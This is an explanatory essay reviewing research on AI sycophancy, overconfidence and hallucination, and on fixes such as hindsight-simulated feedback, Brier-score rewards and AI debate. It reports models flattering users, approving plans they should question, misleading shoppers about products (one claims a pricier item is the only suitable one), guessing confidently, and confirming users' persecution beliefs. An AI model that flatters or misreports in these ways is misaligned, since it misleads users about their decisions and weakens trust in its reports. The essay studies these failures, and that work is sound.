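Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) began their *Science* paper, *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, by measuring how often 11 models approved of things users had done or planned to do. In the paper's best-known result, the models' rate of affirming users' actions was 49 percentage points higher than humans'. The paper words this as "49% more often than humans", and Scientific American's *AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships* repeated it as "49 percent more likely", but the relative increase is much larger.

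The counts are in an appendix to the preprint, which Cheng, Lee and colleagues released in 2025 under the same title. On general requests for advice, people who took a clear position approved of the user's action 39% of the time, and the models averaged 87%. The gap is 48 percentage points, but the relative increase is 123%. On Reddit posts whose writers the forum had judged to be at fault, the models sided with the writer in 51% of cases. The human rate there is zero by construction, so a relative increase can't be calculated. A news article from Stanford (2026) applies the figure of 49 to these two sets of prompts, and their gaps average 49.5 points.

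To count only replies that "took a clear position", the researchers had an AI judge label every reply, then left out those that approved only implicitly or were neutral. This removed 68% of the human answers and between 57% and 86% of each model's. Among all the labeled replies, the models explicitly approved in about 25% and people in about 12%. The difference was larger for explicit disapproval, which appeared in 19% of people's answers and about 3% of the models'. So the models differ from people mostly in how rarely they tell anyone that a plan is a bad idea, which is what the restaurant investor needs to hear.

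### Approval and the willingness to apologize

Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In the first two, participants imagined being in a conflict where a Reddit forum had judged them to be in the wrong. In one conflict, a mother had called her sister delusional for expecting the mother's 16-year-old daughter to make dinner. Participants then read a reply that either took their side or told them they were in the wrong. In the third experiment, people recalled a real conflict of their own and discussed it with a chatbot for eight rounds.

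Afterward, participants rated on seven-point scales how right they had been and how willing they were to repair the relationship, for instance by apologizing. These are the differences between people who got the approving reply and people who got the disapproving one:

| Experiment | Participants | Feeling in the right | Willingness to repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, warm or machine-like tone | 804 | +2.04 | −1.45 |
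| Imagined conflict, reply attributed to a person or an AI | 801 | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| Own conflict, live chat | 800 | +1.04 | −0.49 |

All six differences were statistically significant. People also apologized or admitted fault more often after disapproval, in 75% of their messages to the other person in the conflict, compared with 50% after approval.

Tone made no significant difference to either rating. A machine-like reply that approved of the user affected the ratings about as much as a warm one. This supports treating warmth and reassurance as separate, and suggests that making assistants colder wouldn't help much. When people were told that an AI had written the reply, they trusted it less than the same words attributed to a person, but it influenced them just as much.

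Participants also rated the approving replies 9% to 15% higher in quality. In the live chat, they reported 8% to 9% more trust in the approving chatbot and were 13% more inclined to use it again. Few people seem to have noticed the slant. In written reflections on the live chat, 7% of those who had talked to the approving chatbot called it objective or unbiased, compared with 8% for the other chatbot. Yet the approving chatbot mentioned the other person's point of view in fewer than 10% of its replies.

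The study's weak point is its comparison chatbot, which did not give balanced advice because the researchers had instructed it to treat the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". In the live chat, people rated how right they had been at roughly 4.2 after talking to this chatbot and 5.2 after talking to the approving one. Nobody measured how people would have rated themselves without a chatbot, so the approving chatbot could have raised the ratings, the disapproving one could have lowered them, or both. The researchers acknowledge that they had no neutral condition and explain that people often took neutral replies as approval.

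The same problem affects the ratings. People can prefer a chatbot that takes their side to one that condemns them without preferring comfort to good advice. A rigorous reply to the restaurant investor would question the plan without calling it morally unacceptable, and these experiments can't show how much people would dislike such a reply.

It is also unclear whether the live-chat participants made worse decisions. The researchers asked for fairly minor conflicts in which either side might have had a point, so some of the people who became less willing to apologize may have had nothing to apologize for. Still, a chatbot given only one side of a quarrel has little basis for approving of anyone. When the researchers had GPT-4o and GPT-5 continue the same conversations, those models approved at rates much closer to the approving chatbot's than to the other's.

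### Thirty decisions, with and without a chatbot

Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, included the condition that was missing. Each of their 1,510 participants faced ten of 30 standard economics problems, such as dividing money between a savings account and a stock fund, estimating a tax bill, or deciding how much of $3 to give to a stranger. Participants first stated which way they were leaning, then either decided immediately or talked to a chatbot for about three minutes before deciding. The chatbot ran on GPT-4o or GPT-5.2, with instructions modeled on those of an ordinary consumer assistant.

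This ordinary chatbot was sycophantic by the researchers' measure. It gave 63% more arguments for the user's leaning than against it, or about 62 of every 100 arguments. Its manner was agreeable and flattering in all 30 tasks. If sycophancy makes people more extreme, those leaning one way should have ended up further from those leaning the other way. To test this, Conlon and Schwardmann compared the effect of the chat on the two groups, in standard deviations of the choices people made without a chat:

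change in the gap = (effect on those leaning up) − (effect on those leaning down) = −0.113 − 0.103 = −0.216

People leaning up, toward the higher number (such as giving more money away), chose lower after the chat, and people leaning down chose higher, each by about a tenth of a standard deviation. The 0.22 is how much the gap between the two groups shrank. Without a chat, the gap was 1.03 standard deviations, so the chat closed about a fifth of it. The estimate was negative, meaning the gap narrowed, in 25 of the 30 tasks, though it was at least marginally significant in only ten. The researchers also surveyed 249 experts, and 82% expected the gap to widen.

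Moving toward the middle doesn't always improve a choice, but the chat seems to have helped on problems with a right answer, where it reduced errors by 0.12 standard deviations. Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that even a flattering chatbot tells people things they had overlooked. In one conversation, a participant leaned toward signing up for more paid counting jobs. The chatbot reassured them that this could boost their earnings, but warned them not to overcommit because repetitive tasks can feel longer than expected.

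Another version of the chatbot had one extra instruction, to help people "feel confident in the way they're leaning". The share of its arguments that supported the person's leaning rose to 77%, and almost all of the benefit disappeared. The gap between the groups was only 0.03 standard deviations smaller than without a chat, which is indistinguishable from no effect. People chatted with both versions for similar lengths of time, so extra time to think can't explain why only the first changed their choices.

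On problems with right answers, the more sycophantic chatbot reduced people's errors less than the ordinary one did, but raised their certainty about their choices more. The difference in errors was not significant in every version of the analysis. This is close to a trade of rigor for comfort, although neither chatbot made people's choices more extreme than having no chatbot did.

On a five-point scale, users rated the more sycophantic chatbot 0.07 points less useful and 0.03 points less enjoyable, and they were 1.5 percentage points less likely to want it again. These differences are tiny, and the last is only marginally significant. They are evidence against the idea that people always want more agreement, but they don't show that people would be happier with less agreement than ordinary assistants already give.

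### Why the results seem to clash

Much of the disagreement comes from the studies' different comparison conditions. Cheng and colleagues compared an approving chatbot with a condemning one, while Conlon and Schwardmann's main result comes from comparing an ordinary chatbot with none. Conlon and Schwardmann also tested a second chatbot, and the difference between their two chatbots is the closest match to Cheng and colleagues' comparison. On that comparison, both studies found that more sycophancy leaves people closer to their original positions. An assistant can therefore be more helpful than no assistant but less helpful than it would be if it flattered people less.

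The effect sizes differ, as one would expect from such different comparisons. Judging by the confidence interval, the one-point difference in the live chat is roughly 0.6 standard deviations. Switching from the ordinary chatbot to the more sycophantic one shifted the average person's choice by about 0.1.

The ratings may also be compatible. People liked approval better than condemnation, and an ordinary amount of agreement slightly better than a large amount, so perhaps they prefer an adviser who is mostly on their side but not obviously flattering them. This is a guess from two studies with different tasks, because no single experiment here tested the full range from condemnation to heavy agreement.

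The type of task probably matters as well. Someone deciding how to estimate a tax bill formed a leaning a minute earlier, has no pride invested in it, and can give the chatbot all the relevant facts. Someone describing a fight with a partner has a self-image to protect and gives the chatbot only their side, so a useful counterargument is much harder to produce than in the tax case. Conlon and Schwardmann found the same moderating effect in some moral tasks, such as sharing money, but they accept that sycophancy could do more harm where people's identities are involved. The restaurant decision falls between the two. An assistant could ask about the financial facts, but the investor also wants to be a loyal friend and may have already promised the money.

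Lastly, people can feel more right without choosing worse. In the economic tasks, the ordinary chatbot made people surer of their final choices even as those choices moved away from their initial leanings. Measuring only certainty might have suggested that the chatbot was entrenching people in their initial views. Cheng and colleagues also measured intentions to repair, which fell, but by much less than feelings of being right rose. Intentions are also only a rough guide to whether people try to make amends.

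Other work suggests that heavily engineered chatbots have larger effects than ordinary ones. Rathje and colleagues studied conversations about four divisive political issues. According to Conlon and Schwardmann's summary, standard models did not change people's attitudes, but models told to agree or disagree sometimes did. *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"* (Hedrih, 2026), a report on the same research, states that participants considered the agreeing chatbots unbiased and the disagreeing ones highly biased. If users rate answers this way, they will penalize honest objections as bias.

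### Answers that sound more certain than they are

An answer can also mislead people without approving of anything, by making them too confident that it is right. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) compared a model's confidence in an answer with people's confidence in it after they read the model's explanation. The researchers took the model's confidence from the probabilities it gave to possible answers, which users never see. The calibration gap is the difference between how well the two kinds of confidence match the model's accuracy. The discrimination gap is the difference between how well they distinguish the model's right answers from its wrong ones.

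The 301 participants judged answers to trivia questions and to multiple-choice questions on academic subjects. When people read the models' default explanations, they tended to overestimate how often the models were right. The researchers then had models write nine kinds of explanation, using three lengths and three levels of expressed confidence. Longer explanations made people more confident even when the extra text didn't make the answers more accurate. A five-paragraph approval of the restaurant plan might therefore persuade the investor more than a two-line approval with the same content.

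People also responded to the wording. Both gaps narrowed when the explanation's wording matched the model's confidence, whether low or high. So the models had useful information about their own reliability that their ordinary explanations left out. This result complements the finding that people rely on plain statements almost as much as on emphatic ones.

The study's design may explain part of the overestimate. The researchers chose questions so that the models' confidence was spread fairly evenly from low to high, which left the models right only 50% to 63% of the time. Someone used to an assistant that is usually right would overrate it on such questions. The models tested, GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and a version of GPT-4o, are also now old. The effect of length is harder to dismiss, because the researchers found it by varying the explanations themselves.

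### What people ask for in real conversations

Experiments assign people a chatbot and often a problem, whereas Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) examines what users of its Claude models ask about of their own accord. The company began with a million conversations from March and April 2026 and limited the sample to distinct users. About 38,000 of the remaining conversations, or 6%, were requests for advice about what to do in the person's own life. Health and careers each made up about a quarter of these requests, relationships 12% and personal finance 11%.

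An automatic grader found sycophancy in 9% of these conversations. It checked whether Claude was willing to push back, kept its position when challenged, praised in proportion to merit and spoke frankly. Anthropic wants Claude to avoid, for example, calling an expensive purchase "a great investment in yourself". Two domains stood out, with rates of 25% for relationships and 38% for spirituality. Because relationship conversations were common, they made up about a third of all the sycophantic ones.

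These rates, though lower, measure something different from the 87% approval rate in Cheng and colleagues' tests. That figure can include approval of sensible plans, which isn't sycophantic, and it excludes replies that took no clear position. Anthropic's grader was also another Claude model, which could share some of the habits it was used to detect.

Sycophancy appeared in 18% of conversations where the user pushed back and 9% of those where the user didn't. Users pushed back most often about relationships. An experiment in which people read a single reply would not show how sycophancy varies with pushback.

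Anthropic used these patterns to write artificial conversations for training. Claude produced two responses to each, and a separate copy graded them against the company's written principles. In relationship advice, the next model, Claude Opus 4.7, was sycophantic about half as often as the one before it. Other things changed between the two models, so the company doesn't attribute the whole improvement to the new training. But the example suggests that training on judgments of answers can reduce comfort as well as increase it, if the judge is told to look for sycophancy.

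The other study, *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), searched 1.5 million conversations for ones that could weaken people's control over their own beliefs and decisions. In some, Claude emphatically confirmed a user's belief that others were persecuting them. In others, it passed definite moral judgment on people it knew only from the user's account, or wrote entire personal messages that users seemed to send word for word. Severe cases made up fewer than one in a thousand conversations but were considerably more common in personal areas such as relationships, and the problem grew over time.

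Users gave higher approval ratings to conversations with more potential for this kind of harm. This is the most direct evidence from real use that users can approve of conversations that may be bad for them, and it matters most for companies that train on such ratings, as OpenAI did with the GPT-4o update. It doesn't prove that the harmful element caused the higher ratings. Conversations that help someone through a crisis may be long, emotional and useful in other ways, and people who rate conversations may not be typical users. The researchers also measured only the potential for harm, and they say only that what users like may conflict with what is good for them.

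Transcripts end when the user leaves, and Anthropic acknowledges that it can't tell from them whether Claude changed anyone's mind or whom the person would have asked instead. In 22% of the guidance conversations, people mentioned another source of support, such as family or a professional. Others said they were asking Claude because they couldn't afford or get access to a professional. Slightly poor advice could therefore leave someone better off if they had no other adviser, but worse off if they would otherwise have called an accountant.

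### High stakes, long use and regret

The experiments are brief, and participants have little at stake. Conlon and Schwardmann's participants typically stood to gain or lose a few dollars, and some of their tasks were hypothetical. Cheng and colleagues deliberately avoided serious conflicts, for good ethical reasons. People might scrutinize advice more closely with $60,000 at stake, but they might also want reassurance more, as the Chatbot Arena votes on high-stakes questions suggest. Anthropic found users asking about medication doses, infant care, immigration and debt. It also cites research by the UK's AI Security Institute in which people were very likely to follow AI guidance whether the stakes were low or high.

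Months of use could make the effects larger or smaller. Someone who hears every week that their instincts are sound may stop looking for other opinions, and the approving chatbot in the live chat did make people more inclined to return. But people can also learn to discount flattery. In Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment, the ordinary chatbot moderated people's choices more if they used AI at least weekly. That fits the idea that experience helps, but frequent users may differ from other people in many ways, and three-minute chats about economics problems aren't the same as a long-running conversation about a marriage.

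All the ratings in these experiments came within minutes of the advice, but regret takes time to appear. The investor might give a reassuring answer five stars in March and think very differently about it after the restaurant closes in November. They might also lose the money and still be glad they backed a friend, in which case the advice served them better than the financial loss suggests. To learn how people judge advice later, researchers could randomly give people facing a real decision an ordinary assistant, a franker one or none, then ask them a year later what they did and whether they would do it again.

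## Tests of feedback based on outcomes

Developers need thousands of ratings, and a year is a long time to wait for each one. They can sometimes avoid the wait by simulating the consequences of advice before asking for a rating, or by training on questions whose answers are already known. The rewards used to train CollabLLM also covered more than a single reply, but only up to the end of the conversation, before anyone had acted on the advice.

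### Foresight and hindsight

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, tested the simulated version, which they call reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation. They point out that advice is useful mostly because of what people do with it, so anyone who rates advice immediately is forecasting how useful it will be. The foresight value of a conversation is how well the user expects things to go, given what they believe when it ends. The hindsight value replaces the user's belief with the prediction of a "world model", which simulates what happens after the user acts.

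Some invented numbers show how the two can differ. Suppose the investor values a surviving restaurant at +1, a failed one at −2, and keeping the money at 0. The restaurant has a 50% chance of surviving, but a reassuring reply convinces the investor that the chance is 80%, so they invest.

foresight value = 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 2 = 0.4

hindsight value = 0.5 × 1 − 0.5 × 2 = −0.5

A rigorous reply leaves the investor believing the chance is 50%, and they keep the money. Keeping it scores 0 on both measures. The rigorous reply is therefore rated lower than reassurance when ratings are based on foresight, and higher when they are based on hindsight.

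An assistant can raise the foresight value just by making the user more hopeful. Under hindsight, false hope affects the score only through what the user does, so an assistant that talks someone into a bad investment is scored on the bad result. Liang and colleagues argue that this holds even if the world model makes mistakes. The developer can keep the conversation out of the world model's input so that its mistakes don't depend on what the assistant told the user.

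The argument shows that the assistant has nothing to gain by inflating expectations, but the assistant could still learn to give bad advice. If the world model wrongly put such restaurants' chance of surviving at 70%, investing would appear to be worth 0.1, and the assistant would learn to recommend it. The world model could easily make that mistake if it were a language model that had learned to be upbeat about people's plans.

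### Three simulated advice jobs

The researchers trained Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B to advise customers in an online shop much like the one in *Machine Bullshit*, which Liang and Hu also led. They also set up two similar tasks, recommending restaurants to diners and courses to students. Each customer had one firm requirement, such as a television with 8K resolution, and again only the assistant could see the options' features.

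A larger model, Llama 3.1 70B, played the customers and simulated the outcomes. In the ordinary version, a customer talked to two stores' assistants, made a decision, and immediately chose the store with the better service. In the hindsight version, the customer learned whether the purchase met the requirement before choosing the store. Each job used 10,000 training comparisons.

The researchers scored every decision with a utility formula:

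- 0 if the customer bought nothing
- −1 if the product didn't meet the requirement
- otherwise, the lowest price of any suitable option divided by the price the customer paid

For example, a customer who paid $1,860 for an 8K television when another cost $1,438 would score 0.77. These are the results for Llama 2 in the shop, with satisfaction rescaled to run from −1 to 1:

| Training method | Feedback | Satisfaction | Utility |
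|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | Immediate | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| PPO | Hindsight | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| DPO | Immediate | 0.95 | −0.51 |
| DPO | Hindsight | 0.35 | 0.18 |

With immediate feedback and PPO, customers were almost perfectly satisfied, but average utility was −0.71, which means that at least 71% of them bought something that didn't meet their requirement. During training, satisfaction rose as utility fell. The same happened in the restaurant and course jobs.

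Hindsight raised utility above zero, though 0.18 is still low. A weaker world model did nearly as well, with a utility of 0.12 after PPO when Llama 2 simulated the outcomes itself.

### Regret among real customers

Liang and colleagues then had 200 people in the United States shop with one of two versions of Llama 3, one trained with DPO on immediate feedback and the other on hindsight feedback. Participants rated the service when they made their decision. Those who had bought something then learned whether it met their requirement, rated the service again, and chose whether to keep the product or return it.

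| Measure | Immediate feedback | Hindsight feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction at the time of the decision (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction after learning the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Average utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

Before learning the outcome, people were about equally satisfied with the two assistants, although one led them to much worse purchases. A developer who collected only those first ratings would have had no reason to prefer the better assistant.

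The experiment unusually covers every step from approval to worse decisions, although simulated customers supplied the approval. It had no group using the original Llama 3, so the human results alone can't show how much of the harm came from training on immediate feedback.

The study was also narrow. The 200 people faced only ten shopping scenarios, and the researchers had generated the assistants' replies in advance. To check the simulated customers, the researchers had 30 people judge each of another ten scenarios, and the majority's judgment matched the model's every time. That gives some support for the simulation in shopping but is weak evidence about anything more complicated. Both assistants were small models, and the worse one was trained only to pursue immediate satisfaction, whereas companies usually combine several rewards.

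Most importantly, the right answer was known. Each television either had 8K resolution or didn't, so simulating the outcome mostly meant checking a list. There is no such list for predicting how a restaurant that hasn't opened will do.

The hindsight version of Llama 3 also did better outside the shop. On a set of tests for made-up facts, it scored 0.50, compared with 0.44 for the original and 0.43 for the version trained on immediate feedback. Its sycophancy hardly changed. It shifted 66.7% of its answers with a user's stated preferences, compared with 68.5% for the original.

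### Paying for honest confidence

Where the answer is known, a developer can also reward a model for stating how sure it is. The Brier score, which Glenn Brier proposed for weather forecasts in 1950, is the squared difference between the stated probability and what happened, counted as 1 or 0. Suppose an answer has a 60% chance of being right. These are the expected penalties for stating 60% and 100%:

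0.6 × (0.6 − 1)² + 0.4 × (0.6 − 0)² = 0.24

0.6 × (1 − 1)² + 0.4 × (1 − 0)² = 0.40

In general, if the true chance is p and the model states q, the expected penalty is

p(1 − p) + (q − p)²

The first term is unavoidable uncertainty, and the second is the penalty for misstating it. The model does best by setting q equal to p, which makes the Brier score a "proper" scoring rule.

*Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) subtracted this penalty from the usual reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A model that gives an absurd answer and states 0% confidence avoids the penalty but earns 0. An answer with chance p of being right, stated with confidence p, earns p² on average, or 0.36 at 60%, so the model still gains by finding the answer most likely to be right.

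Not every proper scoring rule works this way. With a logarithmic penalty, the honest 60% answer would earn about −0.07, less than the absurd one.

Damani and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts from two paragraphs. They removed one of the necessary paragraphs from a third of the questions and both from another third, so the model often lacked information it needed. These are the results on HotpotQA and, averaged, on six other benchmarks:

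| Training | Accuracy, HotpotQA | Calibration error, HotpotQA | Accuracy, other benchmarks | Calibration error, other benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Reward for correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Correctness and Brier penalty | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

The penalty nearly eliminated the calibration error on HotpotQA and lowered accuracy by about one point. On math, it reduced the error from 0.26 to 0.10.

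With the correctness reward alone, accuracy and calibration error on HotpotQA add up to 1, which suggests that the model stated nearly 100% confidence in every answer. Its confidence separated right answers from wrong ones no better than chance, with a score of 0.50, but adding the penalty raised this score to 0.69. Leng and colleagues' corrections to reward models didn't improve this separation on CommonsenseQA, perhaps because they relied on raters' preferences instead of checked answers.

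The paper concludes that ordinary reinforcement learning hurts calibration, but its results are more mixed. Calibration error fell from 0.53 to 0.37 on HotpotQA because accuracy rose, and it increased only on the other benchmarks. Even the better-trained model had an error of 0.21 on those benchmarks, so a developer can't assume that calibrated confidence about trivia would carry over to restaurants.

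### Marking the doubtful step

In *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly*, Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026) got similar results with a reward of 2q − q² for a right answer and −q² for a wrong one, which is algebraically identical to the reward that Damani and colleagues used. With training, accuracy rose from 34.5% to 35.8%, and calibration error fell from 0.383 to 0.049. The share of wrong answers that the model gave with more than 70% confidence fell from 88.6% to 3.9%.

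A single number at the end of an answer doesn't tell the user which part is doubtful. In a separate experiment, Guo and colleagues trained a model to insert a marker whenever it became unsure during its reasoning. The rewards were:

| | No marker | Marker |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer | 5 | 3.5 |
| Wrong answer | −2 | 0 |

If p is the chance that the answer is right, leaving out the marker earns 7p − 2 on average and using it earns 3.5p. Using the marker therefore earns more when p is below about 57%.

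The share of wrong answers that contained a marker rose from 38% to 59%. Average accuracy on six sets of factual questions rose from 17.7% to 28.5%, but some of that gain probably came from better formatting. The original model ended with a proper answer line only 59% of the time, while the trained model almost always did.

The investor might find a marker more useful than a percentage. If the assistant noticed it was assuming that the friend's budget could cover a slow first year, it could stop and ask about the budget.

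### Guessing without raters

A model can learn to hide its doubts even when raters don't prefer comforting answers. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) blames the way the field grades models. It compares models to students taking an exam that gives one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or a blank. Leaving a question blank can't earn a point, so the best strategy is always to guess.

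The researchers checked ten widely used benchmarks. Nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, gave partial credit, but under its instructions an admission of ignorance could still score below a passable answer containing made-up facts. Right-or-wrong grading also gives no credit for asking the user to clarify, which may be another reason models answer too soon.

Their remedy is to state a confidence target t in the instructions for each question and to deduct points for mistakes:

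penalty for a wrong answer = t / (1 − t)

When "I don't know" scores 0, answering raises the expected score only if the chance of being right is above the target, t. A target of 50% means a penalty of 1 for a wrong answer, and a target of 75% means a penalty of 3 (the paper has 2, but its formula gives 3). An answer with a 60% chance of being right has an expected score of 0.6 under ordinary grading, 0.2 with the 50% target, and −0.6 with the 75% target. Apart from the adjustment for price, the utility formula in the simulated shop works like a 50% target, because buying nothing scores 0 and buying the wrong thing scores −1.

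This explanation only partly competes with the one based on raters' tastes. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) lists both right-or-wrong grading and RLHF as sources of overconfidence. Kalai and colleagues cite evidence that RLHF and DPO have reduced some false claims, including conspiracy theories and common misconceptions. Preference training could therefore make a model more truthful about popular myths while benchmark scores encourage it to guess about obscure facts.

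Kalai and colleagues prove that the incentive to guess exists, but they don't measure how much of any model's guessing it causes. Damani and colleagues' results give this argument some support, since changing the reward changed the model's stated confidence.

### How often current models guess

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, measures guessing with a set of difficult factual questions. According to Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the "hallucination rate" is

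wrong answers / (wrong answers + partial answers + questions not attempted)

This rate is the share of wrong answers among all the questions a model didn't get right, so it measures how often a model guesses when it doesn't know. The rate was 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon and 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon. In November 2026, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) put OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Sol at 55% and GPT-6.2 Astra at 59%.

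A model can have a high rate and still answer many questions correctly. GPT-6.2 Astra answered more correctly than any model except Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. The ranking can also change with the grading method, as the published scores of an earlier Anthropic model, Claude Fable 5.1, show. It got 68% of the questions right, the most of any model listed with it, and had a net score of 46 after losing a point for every wrong answer, which implies that it got about 22% wrong. Gemini 4 Carbon had a net score of 54 and a rate of 11%, which together imply that it got about 59% right and 5% wrong. Fable 5.1 therefore ranks above Carbon if only right answers count, but below it if each wrong answer subtracts as much as a right answer adds.

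Some rankings have started to move in the direction Kalai and colleagues want. The overall index that Artificial Analysis (2026) introduced in October gives a weight of 10% to the share of these questions a model gets right, 5% to avoiding wrong guesses, and the other 85% to other tests. If the score for avoiding wrong guesses is 100% minus the hallucination rate, a model that gets half the questions right and 5% wrong would raise its expected index score with one more guess only if that guess had at least a 53% chance of being right.

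Presumably all these companies use some form of preference-based training, so the spread from 4% to 59% suggests that such training doesn't necessarily make a model guess often. The spread can't show which stage of training caused it, and the models also differ in size, data and reasoning. A low rate also doesn't guarantee good advice, because a model might readily admit that it doesn't know an obscure date and still tell the investor that things should work out.

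### Training on forecasts that have come due

Damani et al. and Guo et al. asked about facts that were already settled, but the same reward could apply to forecasts. A developer would take a question that was open on a past date, give the model only what people knew then, ask for a probability, and apply the Brier penalty based on what happened later. For example, records of small-business loans might show thousands of restaurants' budgets at opening and whether they survived two years.

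Suppose 60% of those restaurants survived. A model that gave each a 60% chance of survival would have an average penalty of 0.24, while a reassuring model that gave each a 90% chance would have 0.33. If the model could use budgets to split the restaurants into two equal groups with survival rates of 80% and 40%, honest forecasts would reduce the penalty to 0.20. The reward therefore favors finding out about the budget as well as being honest about the odds, which would help against premature closure.

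Tests on old questions can give misleading results, though. The outcome may appear in the model's pretraining data, in which case the test measures recall instead of forecasting. Outcomes also tend to be correlated. One recession can close hundreds of restaurants, so a thousand restaurants may provide much less information than a thousand independent cases. Loan records include only restaurants that got a loan, which may be safer than the ones people ask a chatbot about.

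### Four problems with the restaurant

The obstacles to judging advice about the restaurant don't disappear once outcomes are available.

Some outcomes come late, as when a restaurant looks healthy after six months but closes in its second year. Liang and colleagues prove that hindsight feedback gets closer to the ideal as the simulated period gets longer. Outcomes after that period can account for at most γ^(N+1) of the possible range of value, where N is the number of steps simulated and γ is how much each step counts relative to the one before. If each month counts 95% as much as the previous one, stopping after 12 months could miss up to 51% of that range, and stopping after 36 months up to 15%. Waiting for real outcomes avoids the need to simulate them, but the developer may have replaced the model several times before they arrive.

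Luck also affects the result. A reckless investment sometimes pays off, and the investor will be grateful for the encouragement. Luck mostly averages out in large amounts of data, unlike a preference for comfort, which pushes every rating in the same direction. Still, if good advice led to a good result 60% of the time and poor advice 50% of the time, a study would need about 390 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

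Averaging doesn't help if the training data record only which choice turned out better. Suppose the restaurant would succeed four times out of five, and failure would be five times as bad as success would be good. Investing is a losing bet, with an expected value of 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 5 = −0.2. Yet in 80% of cases, the investor would prefer the advice to invest in hindsight. Training on those comparisons would favor that advice, because a slight preference counts as much as a strong one. To avoid this, raters would have to score how good or bad the result was, or judge many simulated futures at once.

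People also rarely see what would have happened if they had chosen differently. In the simulated shop, a customer wanted the cheapest dishwasher with adjustable racks, and two models had them, at $950 and $770. The assistant trained on hindsight feedback claimed that the $950 model was the only one that met the requirement. The customer bought it, got adjustable racks, and had no reason to complain. Liang and colleagues present this as a failure of "partial" hindsight, in which the customer learns only about the product they bought. They also tested an "oracle" version that revealed everything, which isn't available in real life. An investor whose restaurant survives may never learn that a $20,000 stake would have been enough to open it.

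Finally, outcomes can't show what matters to the investor, who might lose the money and still be glad of the advice. Liang and colleagues recognize that people differ in their preferences and tolerance for risk, and suggest simulating outcomes for each user's own goals. That requires the assistant to know those goals, which the user may not have worked out yet.

### Decisions with checkable parts

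Few hard decisions are entirely checkable or entirely uncheckable. The restaurant decision contains both kinds of question:

| Question | Can outcomes answer it? |
|---|---|
| Will the restaurant still be open in two years? | Yes, by waiting |
| Will the friend's budget last through a slow first year? | Yes, by waiting |
| Would a smaller stake have worked out better? | Only on average, by comparing many similar investors |
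| How much money is it right to risk for a friend? | No |

A developer could train a model on the first two questions with the Brier penalty, and better forecasts would make the decision easier. Much medical and financial advice involves questions like these. For example, a patient choosing between surgery and physiotherapy wants to know the odds of a full recovery, and hospitals can check such forecasts against the outcomes of earlier patients.

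Advice can mislead even when its forecasts are honest. An assistant could correctly give the restaurant a 60% chance of surviving, then spend four paragraphs on the friend's talent without changing its Brier penalty. If the assistant also chose which forecasts to make, it could forecast whether customers would like the food and never mention the chance of losing the savings. Someone has to decide which forecasts an answer must include, and that requires a judgment about good advice that can't be derived from outcomes.

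Other decisions involve almost nothing to forecast. For someone asking whether to leave a partner, the closest thing to an outcome is how they later feel about the choice, but the choice itself may change what they value. They may come to value stability if they stay or independence if they leave, and in either case they may be sincerely glad of the advice they followed.

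## Tests of debate where answers cannot be checked

Someone who can't judge an answer directly may still be able to follow an argument about it. Irving, Christiano and Amodei relied on this idea in 2018 when they proposed training AI models by having them debate each other. A debate about the restaurant could go like this:

1. The developer assigns one copy of a model to argue for investing the $60,000 and another copy to argue against it.
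2. Each copy writes an opening argument.
3. Over the next few rounds, each copy attacks the other's arguments and defends its own. In some versions, the judge can ask questions.
4. The judge picks a winner. In training, the winner earns a reward of 1 and the loser earns 0.

Researchers usually compare debate with consultancy, in which a single model argues for one answer and the judge decides whether to accept it. They typically assign the consultant the wrong answer half the time. Consultancy stands in for ordinary feedback because the judge, like a rater, sees only arguments from models rewarded for winning approval. The two are only roughly similar, since raters often compare two answers, but neither answer has to include criticism of the other.

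The case for debate assumes that refuting a falsehood is easier than defending one. If one side claims that a new restaurant's lease limits an investor's liability, the other can quote the clause that makes the investor a guarantor. A judge who would never have found that clause can still read it. This works only if the other side knows about the clause and the judge understands it. The same method can't refute a claim that diners will love the food, because the restaurant hasn't opened.

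*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) describes mixed results from early tests of debate. In 2022, short debates did not help people answer questions about long passages. Debate did better in 2023 and 2024 tests where the debaters could read a passage that the judge couldn't see. A 2024 study found that without this advantage, debate didn't consistently beat having an AI judge answer the question directly.

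### People judging contested claims

*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka et al., 2025) tested debate on people who already had strong opinions. The participants were 34 people with mainstream views about COVID-19 and 34 skeptics, who believed that the virus was man-made and that vaccines or masks didn't work. They judged whether specific claims were true, such as that cloth masks block fewer viral particles than surgical ones, and rated their confidence. They then went through three rounds of debate or consultancy with GPT-4o and answered again. The models could cite both reliable sources and misinformation.

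| Judges | Accuracy before and after debate | Accuracy before and after consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| Mainstream | 64.2% → 71.1% | 63.4% → 55.9% |
| Skeptical | 62.0% → 69.0% | 59.3% → 64.3% |
| All | 63.2% → 70.1% | 61.4% → 60.0% |

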